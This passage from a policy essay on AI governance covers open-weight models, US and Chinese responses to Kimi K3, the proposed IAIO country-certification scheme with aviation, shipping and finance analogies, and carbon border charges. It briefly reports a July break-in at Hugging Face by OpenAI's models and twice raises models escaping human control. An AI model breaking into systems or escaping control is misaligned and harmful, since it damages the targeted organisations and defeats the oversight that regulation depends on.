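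The better a model performs at the start, the stronger the incentive its developer needs to open it. At a threshold of 0.2, the developer opens the strong model only if the penalty exceeds about 0.24. For a weak model with α₀ = 0.1, a penalty of about 0.002 is enough, because the model earns little as a closed product and the specialist can improve it a lot. Qiu and colleagues find that regulation can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, but can at most shift profit from the developer to the specialist when it is strong.

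Applied to the AI Act, the game suggests that the exemption will mostly encourage developers of weaker models to publish. The Act removes the exemption for models with systemic risk, so their developers face the regulatory cost whether or not they publish. The exemption also has little effect on a foreign developer that never expected to pay the penalty.

The paper generally treats openness and performance as good, though it acknowledges that a regulator must also consider safety risks. A regulator more worried about leakage might, for example, add a cost to publishing the most dangerous models instead of exempting them. The game has only one developer, so it cannot show whether users would then turn to an open model from elsewhere.

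### Kimi K3 and the American response

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. According to Sharma, independent measures placed the model within one generation of the leading American models. American officials had eleven days to respond before anyone could download the weights, but they had no obvious way to stop a company in China from uploading them.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House* on 23 July that a White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to make its model. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Officials were reportedly considering security warnings, limits on government purchases and use of the Entity List instead of a ban. Exporters need a licence to send American goods and technology to the foreign organisations on that list. The next day, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for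 Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to it.

Sharma reported that by early September the administration was also considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called sanctions "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

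Putting Moonshot on the Entity List restricts what Americans may send to the company, so it could slow the next model by making chips harder to get, but it would not remove existing copies of K3. Liability for hosting would have affected many American businesses that use K3, because they depend on rented servers. Neither measure would have affected someone who had a copy of K3 and a computer powerful enough to run it.

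The administration had already been reluctant to use the Entity List against a model developer. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

Since July, the government has taken narrower measures. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology and stop buying it (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). The order also covers other companies' services built with DeepSeek. A defence law had already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days.

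In November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including the Singapore firm Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department did not say in the rule that any diversion had happened. As of early December, the administration does not appear to have listed Moonshot or banned Americans from using its models.

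Sharma thinks a ban on downloads might be unlawful, and that this explains why every restriction Congress has passed works through government purchasing. These restrictions can also affect private customers, because a software company that sells to both them and federal agencies may drop DeepSeek from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions, just as a developer may comply everywhere when k is large.

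The October order is nevertheless poor evidence of how a safety condition works. Its stated reasons include the transfer of sensitive data to China and the tracking of users, dangers that are most obvious when people use DeepSeek's own app. An agency that ran the weights on an isolated server would avoid most of them, but the order excludes the model anyway. DeepSeek could not regain access by passing a test, so the order gives it no reason to make its models safer.

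### Would a ban on open models help?

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless governments ban the models that fail, including open ones. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. The article compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

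The comparison with guns is fair up to a point. A law can reduce harm without stopping every criminal, and many people who misuse AI are probably not determined enough to rent a foreign server. But each stolen or smuggled gun is a separate object, while anyone with one copy of a model can make a million more at almost no cost. A ban would therefore do more to prevent careless or casual misuse than to stop a group trying to build a weapon.

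A ban would also be most effective against the people who benefit from open models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) warns that it would put American researchers at a disadvantage while the rest of the world kept using the models. The article also points to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. Hugging Face defended itself using GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

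Open-weight models also help regulators. Officials in Brussels can test one without asking the developer for access, and independent researchers can check their results. Neither group can see how the developer trained the model, but both can examine it far more closely than they could a hosted chatbot.

Open models also encourage competition, because specialists can adapt them without paying the developer and businesses that dislike one host's prices can move to another. Governments that own neither a leading developer nor many chips care about control as well as price. Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese base models, which Sharma sees as a way to avoid depending on either country.

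The June order against Anthropic strengthened this argument. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day outage helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives. The US government could not have shut off an open-weight model that a company in Jakarta was running on its own machines.

The same independence causes leakage. If a country requires costly tests for hosted models but exempts open-weight ones, some customers will switch from a tested model to an untested one without crossing a border. Applying the requirement to cloud companies and business users would prevent much of this switching at home, but not in third countries, where a free model may be the most attractive one available.

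For those countries, Sharma recommends offering open American models, with affordable computing power and financing, instead of imposing restrictions. If those models had also passed safety tests, they could draw users away from untested ones in places where no American or European order applies. But they could not be recalled either, so the tests would have to be good.

### China may restrict its own exports

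The developer's home government, unlike foreign regulators, can act before the weights are public. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule to control exports of certain advanced model weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. The United States largely gave up its opportunity to act early, because a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights, which would have made them available even to the countries the rule was meant to keep them from. The government rescinded the rule that May.

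China has been moving towards tighter control. In July, as American officials debated what to do about K3, Beijing was reportedly weighing limits on foreign access to Chinese AI, including open-weight models. President Xi Jinping praised "open source and openness" in a speech, which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* disagreed, because the phrase dates from a 2017 plan and the government emphasizes security and control as much as openness. The article concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

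On 16 October China published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other technologies would need a licence. A separate rule requiring exporters to register in advance took effect the same day, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

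AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through an API. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for further open-source exports.

A foreign customer could therefore keep paying for answers from a model in China, but sending the model itself abroad might require permission. This makes sense for a government that wants to sell AI without losing control of it. It would also suit a foreign safety regulator, which can block an API but cannot recall weights. The draft will do little to restrict open releases if officials approve every application under the simplified licensing, but if they refuse some, Chinese export controls could do more than any European law to keep dangerous open models out of Europe.

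The controls are not a safety test, though. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, but China would also be protecting its technology and secrets. A model could be dangerous to foreigners without containing anything Beijing wants to keep at home.

### Why Moonshot removed hacking material

On 23 October, a week after the draft appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The weights became public on 4 November.

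Filtering the training data suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with the weights can undo a refusal with a little extra training, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and train the model on it. The benefit here was modest, since Moonshot's previous model scored 33% and the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Skill at hacking probably comes in part from skill at programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

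Moonshot may have removed the hacking material for the reason it gave. But since July it had also faced the threat of being added to the Entity List, and American hosting companies had faced possible liability for carrying its models. The removal gave both Moonshot and its hosts a safety measure to cite in their defense. Beijing's interest in export limits was another reason for caution, although the October draft came too late to have had much influence on a model a week from release. Paying customers may also have wanted a safer product.

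The public evidence does not show which of these motives Moonshot had. If it was concerned only about misuse, its choice provides little evidence about whether foreign governments can influence an open-weight developer. If it wanted to stay off the Entity List or keep its American hosts, the threat of restrictions changed a model before anyone could download it, which no ban on K3 could have done.

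## Certifying countries instead of companies

Once Moonshot had decided to publish Kimi K3, only the Chinese government could have stopped it. Other governments might do better to give China and every other country with AI developers a reason to regulate those developers.

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, in which a new International AI Organization (IAIO) would judge how well each country regulates AI. Member countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, so a government that regulated its AI developers poorly would risk its exporters' access to those markets.

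### What the organisation would do

The IAIO would write minimum safety standards with national regulators. Each country would put the standards into its own law and appoint a regulator to enforce them. IAIO auditors would then check that the law matched the standards and that the regulator could enforce it. The second check matters because a country can copy a law in a few months without hiring anyone who understands AI. The IAIO could not punish a country that failed, so its members would do that through their own rules on imports and sales.

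The import rule is broad. A product would qualify only if developers had trained every AI model involved in making it in a certified country, even if the finished product contained no AI. (An appendix to the proposal argues that trade law permits such a rule.)

If Canada had a certificate, the bank in Frankfurt could buy a chatbot from Northlight, the imaginary developer in Toronto, without anyone in Europe examining the chatbot. Canadian officials would inspect the computers in Toronto, which EU inspectors are not allowed to do. They could also oversee models that Northlight trains but never sells, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts.

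Certifying countries also puts more sales at stake. On its own, Northlight would rather give up €6 million in European sales than spend €8 million guarding its weights. But if Canada lost its certificate, every company that used Canadian AI in its products would lose access to the members' markets. If those companies sell €2 billion a year there, Canada's government has good reason to make Northlight spend the €8 million, and Northlight could not avoid the expense by withdrawing from Europe.

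This arrangement hurts careful companies in badly regulated countries. If Canada failed its audit, a Canadian developer that met every standard would still lose its foreign customers, and spending more on safety would not win them back. It could only lobby its government or move to a certified country. Moving would be the reverse of regulatory arbitrage, since the developer would be seeking stricter regulation.

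### Three licences

Trager and colleagues leave countries free to choose how they meet the standards, but sketch one approach built on three licences.

| Licence for | Who would need it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Anyone developing or deploying a model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations | Tell the regulator about the data, training method and hardware in advance; have the firm or an outside evaluator assess the risks; prevent unauthorised copying |
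| A firm | Companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power | Show that systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; have a record of compliance |
| A data centre | Operators with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips | Refuse to serve unlicensed firms and projects; account for all chips; report customers who train frontier models |

The data-centre licence backs up the other two, because a developer that hid a project from the regulator would still need somewhere to train the model, and an operator that helped could lose its business. All three licences take effect before a model goes on sale, which makes them better suited to open-weight models than any condition on sales. A Chinese regulator with these powers could have examined Kimi K3 before anyone outside Moonshot had a copy.

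The example threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it. They could have reason to lower it, because better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations, or to raise it, because many ordinary models cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Developers might also split a training run among several data centres that are each too small to need a licence. To address this, the proposal would have operators report such work and would take account of how close together the chips are.

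Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms, which would cost less than building their own agency and might be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, once compared its work to lift inspections, which people would trust less if the building's owner carried them out.

Members could also deny uncertified countries the chips that developers need. Governments already coordinate export controls on missile technology, chemicals and nuclear equipment, partly to stop a buyer refused by one country from buying from another. The proposal makes chip denial optional. If members adopted it, a country would need certification to receive chips, but governments could still withhold them for other reasons. Denial could influence a country that has few AI exports to lose, including one whose developers release their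 model weights for free. It would require policing, though, because smugglers can send chips through third countries, as American officials feared when they blacklisted Megaspeed.

### Keeping technical secrets at home

An inspector who examines a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety may also learn how to build one. Governments would worry about international inspectors taking that knowledge to a rival country. Under the IAIO, each country's officials would inspect its own developers, and international auditors would examine the officials' work. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" between a developer's secrets and the rest of the world.

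The firewall works less well when the IAIO writes its standards. Suppose an American developer finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power. A model trained with 10²³ operations could then be as dangerous as one that used to need 10²⁴, and the IAIO should lower its threshold. But to do so it would need to know that the method exists, and that fact alone is valuable to a competitor.

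Some measures would partly solve this problem. Officials can estimate how efficient a developer's methods are from the computing power it used and its test results, without seeing the methods. The IAIO could copy the IAEA's procedures for handling intelligence reports, which include restricting access to a few employees and punishing leaks. A country could also recommend a standard without explaining why it is necessary. But if American officials asked for a lower threshold and gave no reason, China might suspect that they wanted to slow Chinese companies down. Trager and colleagues accept that such procedures will not fully solve the problem.

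### Making members enforce the rules

International agreements often fail because punishing a country that breaks them also harms the countries imposing the punishment, and each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate.

Suppose that refusing uncertified products costs a member €1 billion a year in lost trade, and that it sells €6 billion of AI products to other members. If enforcement is voluntary, the member can save the €1 billion and leave enforcement to others. If enforcement is a condition of certification, a member that stops enforcing saves €1 billion but puts €6 billion in sales at risk. Members would then need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas they usually need to act together to enforce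 them.

The same rule could make the agreement collapse. If the largest member, which bought €4 billion of those products, left, the remaining member would have only €2 billion of sales to protect. It would also have to start refusing products from the country that left, which might raise its enforcement cost from €1 billion to €4 billion. It would then be better off leaving too, and its departure would weaken the case for any other member to stay. Trager and colleagues admit that the exit of a few key markets, or perhaps just one, could set off such a cascade. The agreement might then fall back to voluntary enforcement or end.

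They present mandatory enforcement as an option because it would take more political will to launch. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter article by Trager, Kreps and Harack, includes the import ban among the standards for certification and suggests that a few major players could start the regime. The threat of exclusion is weak while the group is small, so its strength depends largely on how the group grows.

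Some evidence favours attaching trade penalties to an agreement. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. However, governments may be more willing to accept penalties on subjects where they already agree, in which case the penalties explain only part of the success.

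### Aviation ratings

The proposal borrows most directly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. Individual governments decide what to do about a country that falls short. China, for instance, recognises a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country applies standards at least as strict as ICAO's.

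After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, began designing its own programme to assess foreign aviation authorities instead of individual airlines. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* describes two ratings, Category 1 for countries that oversee their airlines in line with ICAO standards and Category 2 for those that do not, for example because they lack the necessary laws.

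Category 2 is a fairly mild penalty. When the FAA gave Malaysia that rating in 2019, Malaysian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico, a much bigger market for American airlines, lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021, and the FAA sent experts there several times over two years to help fix the problems. Once Mexico regained the rating, its airlines could add routes, and American airlines could again sell tickets for Mexican airlines' flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Mexico and Malaysia in Category 1 and Bangladesh in Category 2 as of April 2025.

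Mexico's case suggests that a country rating can get a government to repair its regulator, at least when the rating comes with practical help. The case does not show how much the lost routes contributed or whether Mexican flights became safer.

International audits and national ratings can also differ. AirInsight (2026) reports that Argentina has held Category 1 since 2005, although an ICAO audit in 2022 found that it met only 60.47% of international standards. FAA inspectors returned in April 2026 to decide whether it should keep the rating. If the IAIO's members could likewise interpret audits for themselves, they might overlook a friendly country's failings.

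A freeze on new business might still suit AI better than the complete ban that Trager and colleagues propose. An airline can keep earning money from its existing routes for years, but AI models go out of date within months. If a country's developers could keep selling their current models abroad but not release new ones there, the country would soon feel the effect, while foreign customers would have time to find another supplier. Governments may also be more willing to use a penalty that does not shut down services their own citizens depend on.

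In support of the ICAO model, Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. ICAO's regular audits of countries cannot explain most of this improvement, because they did not begin until the 1990s and the same 75 years also brought jet engines, better radar and better weather forecasts. A better test would compare accident rates in countries that lost Category 1 with those in similar countries that kept it.

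### Ships and their flags

Shipping has a long history of the arbitrage that worries AI regulators. Owners can register a ship in a country where they do no other business, and that country, whose flag the ship flies, is responsible for the ship's safety. Owners therefore have an incentive to choose a lenient country.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits countries but cannot punish them. Instead, if a country falls out of compliance with important standards, other countries can detain its ships or refuse them entry to port. Ships from compliant countries may also face expensive inspections and delays if they have dealt with ports in a non-compliant country, which is a little like the IAIO's rule on supply chains.

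Port inspectors use a country's record to help decide which ships to inspect more closely. They can check a ship's hull, engine and lifeboats, which can also reveal whether the country's record is accurate. AI regulators could similarly test models from poorly rated countries more thoroughly instead of banning them all. This would let in some careful companies that a ban would exclude. It would work for dangers that show up in tests, such as a model's ability to help with weapons, but not for poor protection of the model's weights.

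Trager and colleagues support their case with figures from aviation and finance, not shipping. Panama and Liberia still have two of the world's largest ship registries, although few of the owners are based there, so audits have not stopped owners from choosing the flag that suits them. Audits may have made that choice less dangerous by raising the standard that a popular flag must meet, and a minimum standard for AI could do no more than that.

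### What grey-listing does to a country's finances

Researchers have measured the effects of country ratings most carefully in finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It judges whether countries have the right laws and whether those laws achieve 11 defined outcomes. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on its grey list if they have promised to fix them, and on its black list if they are not cooperating.

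The grey list carries no official sanctions, but private banks react to it because they risk heavy penalties if they handle dirty money. Many use automated systems to score countries by risk, and update them when the FATF publishes its lists three times a year. A new listing can therefore bring extra checks on every payment, or lead a foreign bank to end its relationship with banks in the listed country.

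Early studies disagreed about how much this costs a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, reviewed several of them, including one by Kudrle and another by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, before making their own estimate for the International Monetary Fund. The most recent estimate comes from Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*

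| Study | Sample | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) | Countries on the SWIFT payment network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received from abroad |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
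| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, with most data from 2005–2022 | Banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The effect of grey-listing is hard to measure, mainly because listed countries have weak institutions, which might discourage investors even without a list. Banks may also pull back during the evaluation, long before the FATF publishes its decision. Lagarda and Verastegui address the first problem by comparing each country with its own past and using machine learning to choose among many economic control variables. For the second, they look for a sudden change at the date of publication. They find that inflows fall by 1.2–1.4 percentage points at that date, so the listing itself seems to matter, beyond what investors already knew about the country. Their attempt to isolate this effect may help explain why their estimate is so much smaller than Kida and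 Paetzold's.

For a country with a quarterly GDP of €50 billion, a fall of 1.3–2.6% of GDP means €650 million to €1.3 billion less money coming in. Inflows recover by only 40–70% when the country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A penalty that outlasts the offence is unfair to a country that has reformed. It also weakens listed countries' incentive to reform, though it strengthens the incentive to stay off the list.

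These studies measure money moving through banks, not money laundering. Some of the missing money may have moved into cryptocurrency or informal transfers, which are harder for officials to monitor.

The evidence that listing improves regulation is less precise. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) concludes that grey listing has driven successful reforms, as countries carry out the action plans they agree to. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But there is no comparison group to show what countries would have done without the lists, and a government can comply by passing laws that it barely enforces. Lagarda and Verastegui cite other researchers who argue that listing traps poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. In its latest round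 of evaluations, which began in late 2025, the FATF gives more weight to whether the laws work in practice.

Experience in finance suggests that a public list of countries with weak AI regulation could have some effect even without an import ban, but only if private buyers had a reason to avoid those countries. Banks avoid grey-listed countries because they fear penalties for their own part in money laundering, but a furniture company that buys a chatbot from a badly regulated country currently has little to fear. Governments could change that by making business customers liable for harm caused by uncertified models.

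### Who would fail the United States or China?

Most countries penalised under these systems are small compared with those penalising them. In February 2021, the grey list included 19 jurisdictions, among them Albania, Jamaica and Pakistan, but no G7 country. Lagarda and Verastegui find that inflows fall mainly in emerging and developing economies.

In AI the positions are reversed, because the United States and China, where the leading developers are, most need good regulators. If the United States failed its audit, the other members would have to refuse American models and every product made using them. Few governments could do that without seriously damaging their own companies. The others would be tempted to press the auditors to find American regulation adequate.

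Trager and colleagues also expect the great powers to find it harder to cooperate on AI audits than on nuclear inspections. Existing nuclear powers share an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, but in AI they are rivals, and each might use an audit to learn about the others' developers. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. The seats might persuade the United States and China to join, but would give them influence over the body that audits them.

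The two countries do share some interests. For instance, neither wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon. A narrow standard on such misuse and on the theft of model weights would therefore have a better chance than one covering everything from bias to propaganda.

### Military projects and unsettled standards

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. They argue that arms control is slow and often fails, so rules for companies, which were building most frontier models, should not wait for it. They also expect civilian standards to make military AI somewhat safer, since armies rely on civilian technology.

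The exclusion nevertheless lets a country place its riskiest project under its defence ministry and keep its certificate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At the least, the IAIO would have to require a licence for any military model that its developer later sold to civilians.

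Certification also needs a standard. Aviation inspectors can draw on a century of crash investigations, but there is still no agreed test for whether an AI model might escape human control. The IAIO proposal is conditional on countries first reaching enough consensus. If the organisation began work too early, it might certify only that a country's developers had completed the required paperwork. The organisation could start with less disputed requirements, such as guarding weights, reporting incidents and having a regulator with the power to stop a release.

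### Tracing AI through a supply chain

Even with good standards and honest auditors, officials would still have to recognise products that used uncertified AI. They may not be able to tell from the finished product, as with the Vietnamese software company's programs. A manufacturer may not know which models its suppliers used, let alone where developers trained them.

Trager and colleagues compare the problem with timber, because planks from a protected forest look like any others. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies wood by checking every company that handles it on the way to the shop. They also point to ways of marking digital files to record their origin. Such marks could help with pictures and video, but a programmer can copy a few lines of AI-written code into a file by hand without leaving a mark.

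Open-weight models make tracing even harder. If a French company adapts a model from an uncertified country and sells the result under its own name, the product appears to come from France. The rule would have to cover every earlier model the product is derived from, and the French company would have to keep honest records.

Members could limit the rule to AI systems themselves. Regulators can ask a company that sells a chatbot where its developer trained the model, and can punish the company for lying. Such a rule would reduce uncertified countries' trade less than the full ban would, but officials might be able to enforce it.

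### Private regulators

A government could license private regulators instead of certifying other countries. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensing companies to regulate AI. A government would choose the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and require every AI developer to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving that outcome, and would lose their licences if they failed to achieve it. If several governments licensed the same regulator, a developer that satisfied it could sell in all their markets.

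Letting companies qualify individually would remove the main unfairness of certifying countries, because Northlight could qualify even if Canada had no AI law. But Canada would then have less reason to pass one, and a developer that sold nothing in the participating countries could avoid inspection.

Developers would also prefer a lenient regulator, and private regulators would prefer a lenient government to license them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Governments would have to watch the private regulators closely, and they would need some of the technical experts that the scheme was meant to let them do without.

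The United States has been considering a related idea. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. A single regulator would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient one, but would lack the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under the White House's control. The IAIO's auditors would also need to check whether each country's regulator is independent, because one that takes orders from a president may enforce the law only against the president's opponents.

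### A conditional treaty

In a 2025 review of proposals for international agreements, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten recommended a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers of models above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Governments would promise in advance to stop a dangerous project without having to agree today that any current project is dangerous.

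Trade penalties are poorly suited to such an emergency. If a model in training seems about to escape control, its home country's exporters may not lose sales until long after the damage is done. A treaty that allowed the institutes to stop the training would be quicker. But a pause achieves little if a leading developer's country stays outside the treaty, and its audits and pauses give that country no commercial reason to join. The two approaches could support each other if the IAIO certified only countries that had given someone the power to pause training.

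### How far governments have come

By December 2026, no government had set up anything like the IAIO. Trager and colleagues had hoped that countries would agree on its structure within six months of a global summit. They noted that 52 governments took about a month in 1944 to negotiate the treaty that created ICAO.

Governments have begun to discuss parts of the idea. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway led a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that more than 20 leaders supported it. By October, more than 30 did, most of them European, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). The leaders also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene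 governments when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Convening governments is a much weaker power than ordering a pause, but it would give them an occasion to discuss one.

Komaitis supports the testing but doubts that it needs a new institution. Few governments can examine a frontier model without relying on its developer for evidence, so he would first build up national expertise and then connect it across countries, much as separate organisations with different tasks coordinate the internet. The IAIO would also leave inspections to national regulators, so it is less centralised than the overseer he fears. His point about expertise still applies to it, because auditors can't certify a regulator that doesn't know how to test a model.

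In the United States, by contrast, President Trump brought top executives together in September to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An organisation that certifies public regulators would have little to examine in a country that relied on companies to regulate themselves.

On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China is on that list.

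The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" leaves room for one country to accept another's standards, the basic step in jurisdictional certification. The Dutch version also adds verification to the areas where the Canadian version called for immediate results. But the declaration provides for no audits of national regulators and no trade penalty for failure. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

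The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, when its scientific panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

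The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks. He named aviation among the technologies that had earned trust because governments held their makers to account. But a Secretary-General cannot compel countries to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes. Britain may provide another forum, since it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

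The governments that signed in Paris could start a small certification scheme of their own, but they would have to decide how to treat the American companies that also signed. If the scheme certified only countries, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep every promise they made in Paris and still lose access to the members' markets because the US government had not joined.

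## The carbon border charge and what an AI version would measure

A border charge would be less severe for OpenAI and Anthropic than an import ban. They could keep selling in the members' markets without the US government's help, but would pay an amount meant to offset any advantage they gained from weaker rules at home. The EU already has such a charge for carbon, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM).

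Heavy-industry factories in the EU need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, which they can buy on the EU's carbon market. A steelmaker in India doesn't need one, so European buyers could switch to Indian steel, and emissions would move abroad instead of falling. For years the EU dealt with this by giving heavy industry many of its allowances for free, which helped keep factories in Europe but weakened their reason to pollute less. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) gradually replaces the free allowances with a charge on imports.

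### How the EU calculates the charge

The charge applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). For each tonne of a product, the importer owes:

(E − f × B) × P − C

E is the product's embedded emissions, the tonnes of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other gases) emitted in making it and its main ingredients. B is a benchmark based on the cleanest tenth of European plants, and f is the share of that benchmark for which European producers still get free allowances. P is the price of a certificate covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. C is any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

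If the foreign factory measures its emissions and an accredited verifier confirms the result, the importer can use that figure for E. Otherwise it uses a default value, which the European Commission sets for each product and country. For hot-rolled steel from India the default is 4.28 tonnes, according to Greensutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?*, plus a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The mark-up allows for plants that are dirtier than their country's average, and it gives cleaner ones a reason to measure. Small exporters may still prefer the default, because verification costs money however little they ship. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), which summarises research by the climate think tank Sandbag, puts the break-even point for flat steel at about 550 tonnes a year in 2026.

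P follows the price at the EU's own allowance auctions. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 (Smith, *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*) and €75.28 in the second (EUROMETAL, *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*). It rose in the third (Oral, 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*). From 2027 the Commission will set the price weekly.

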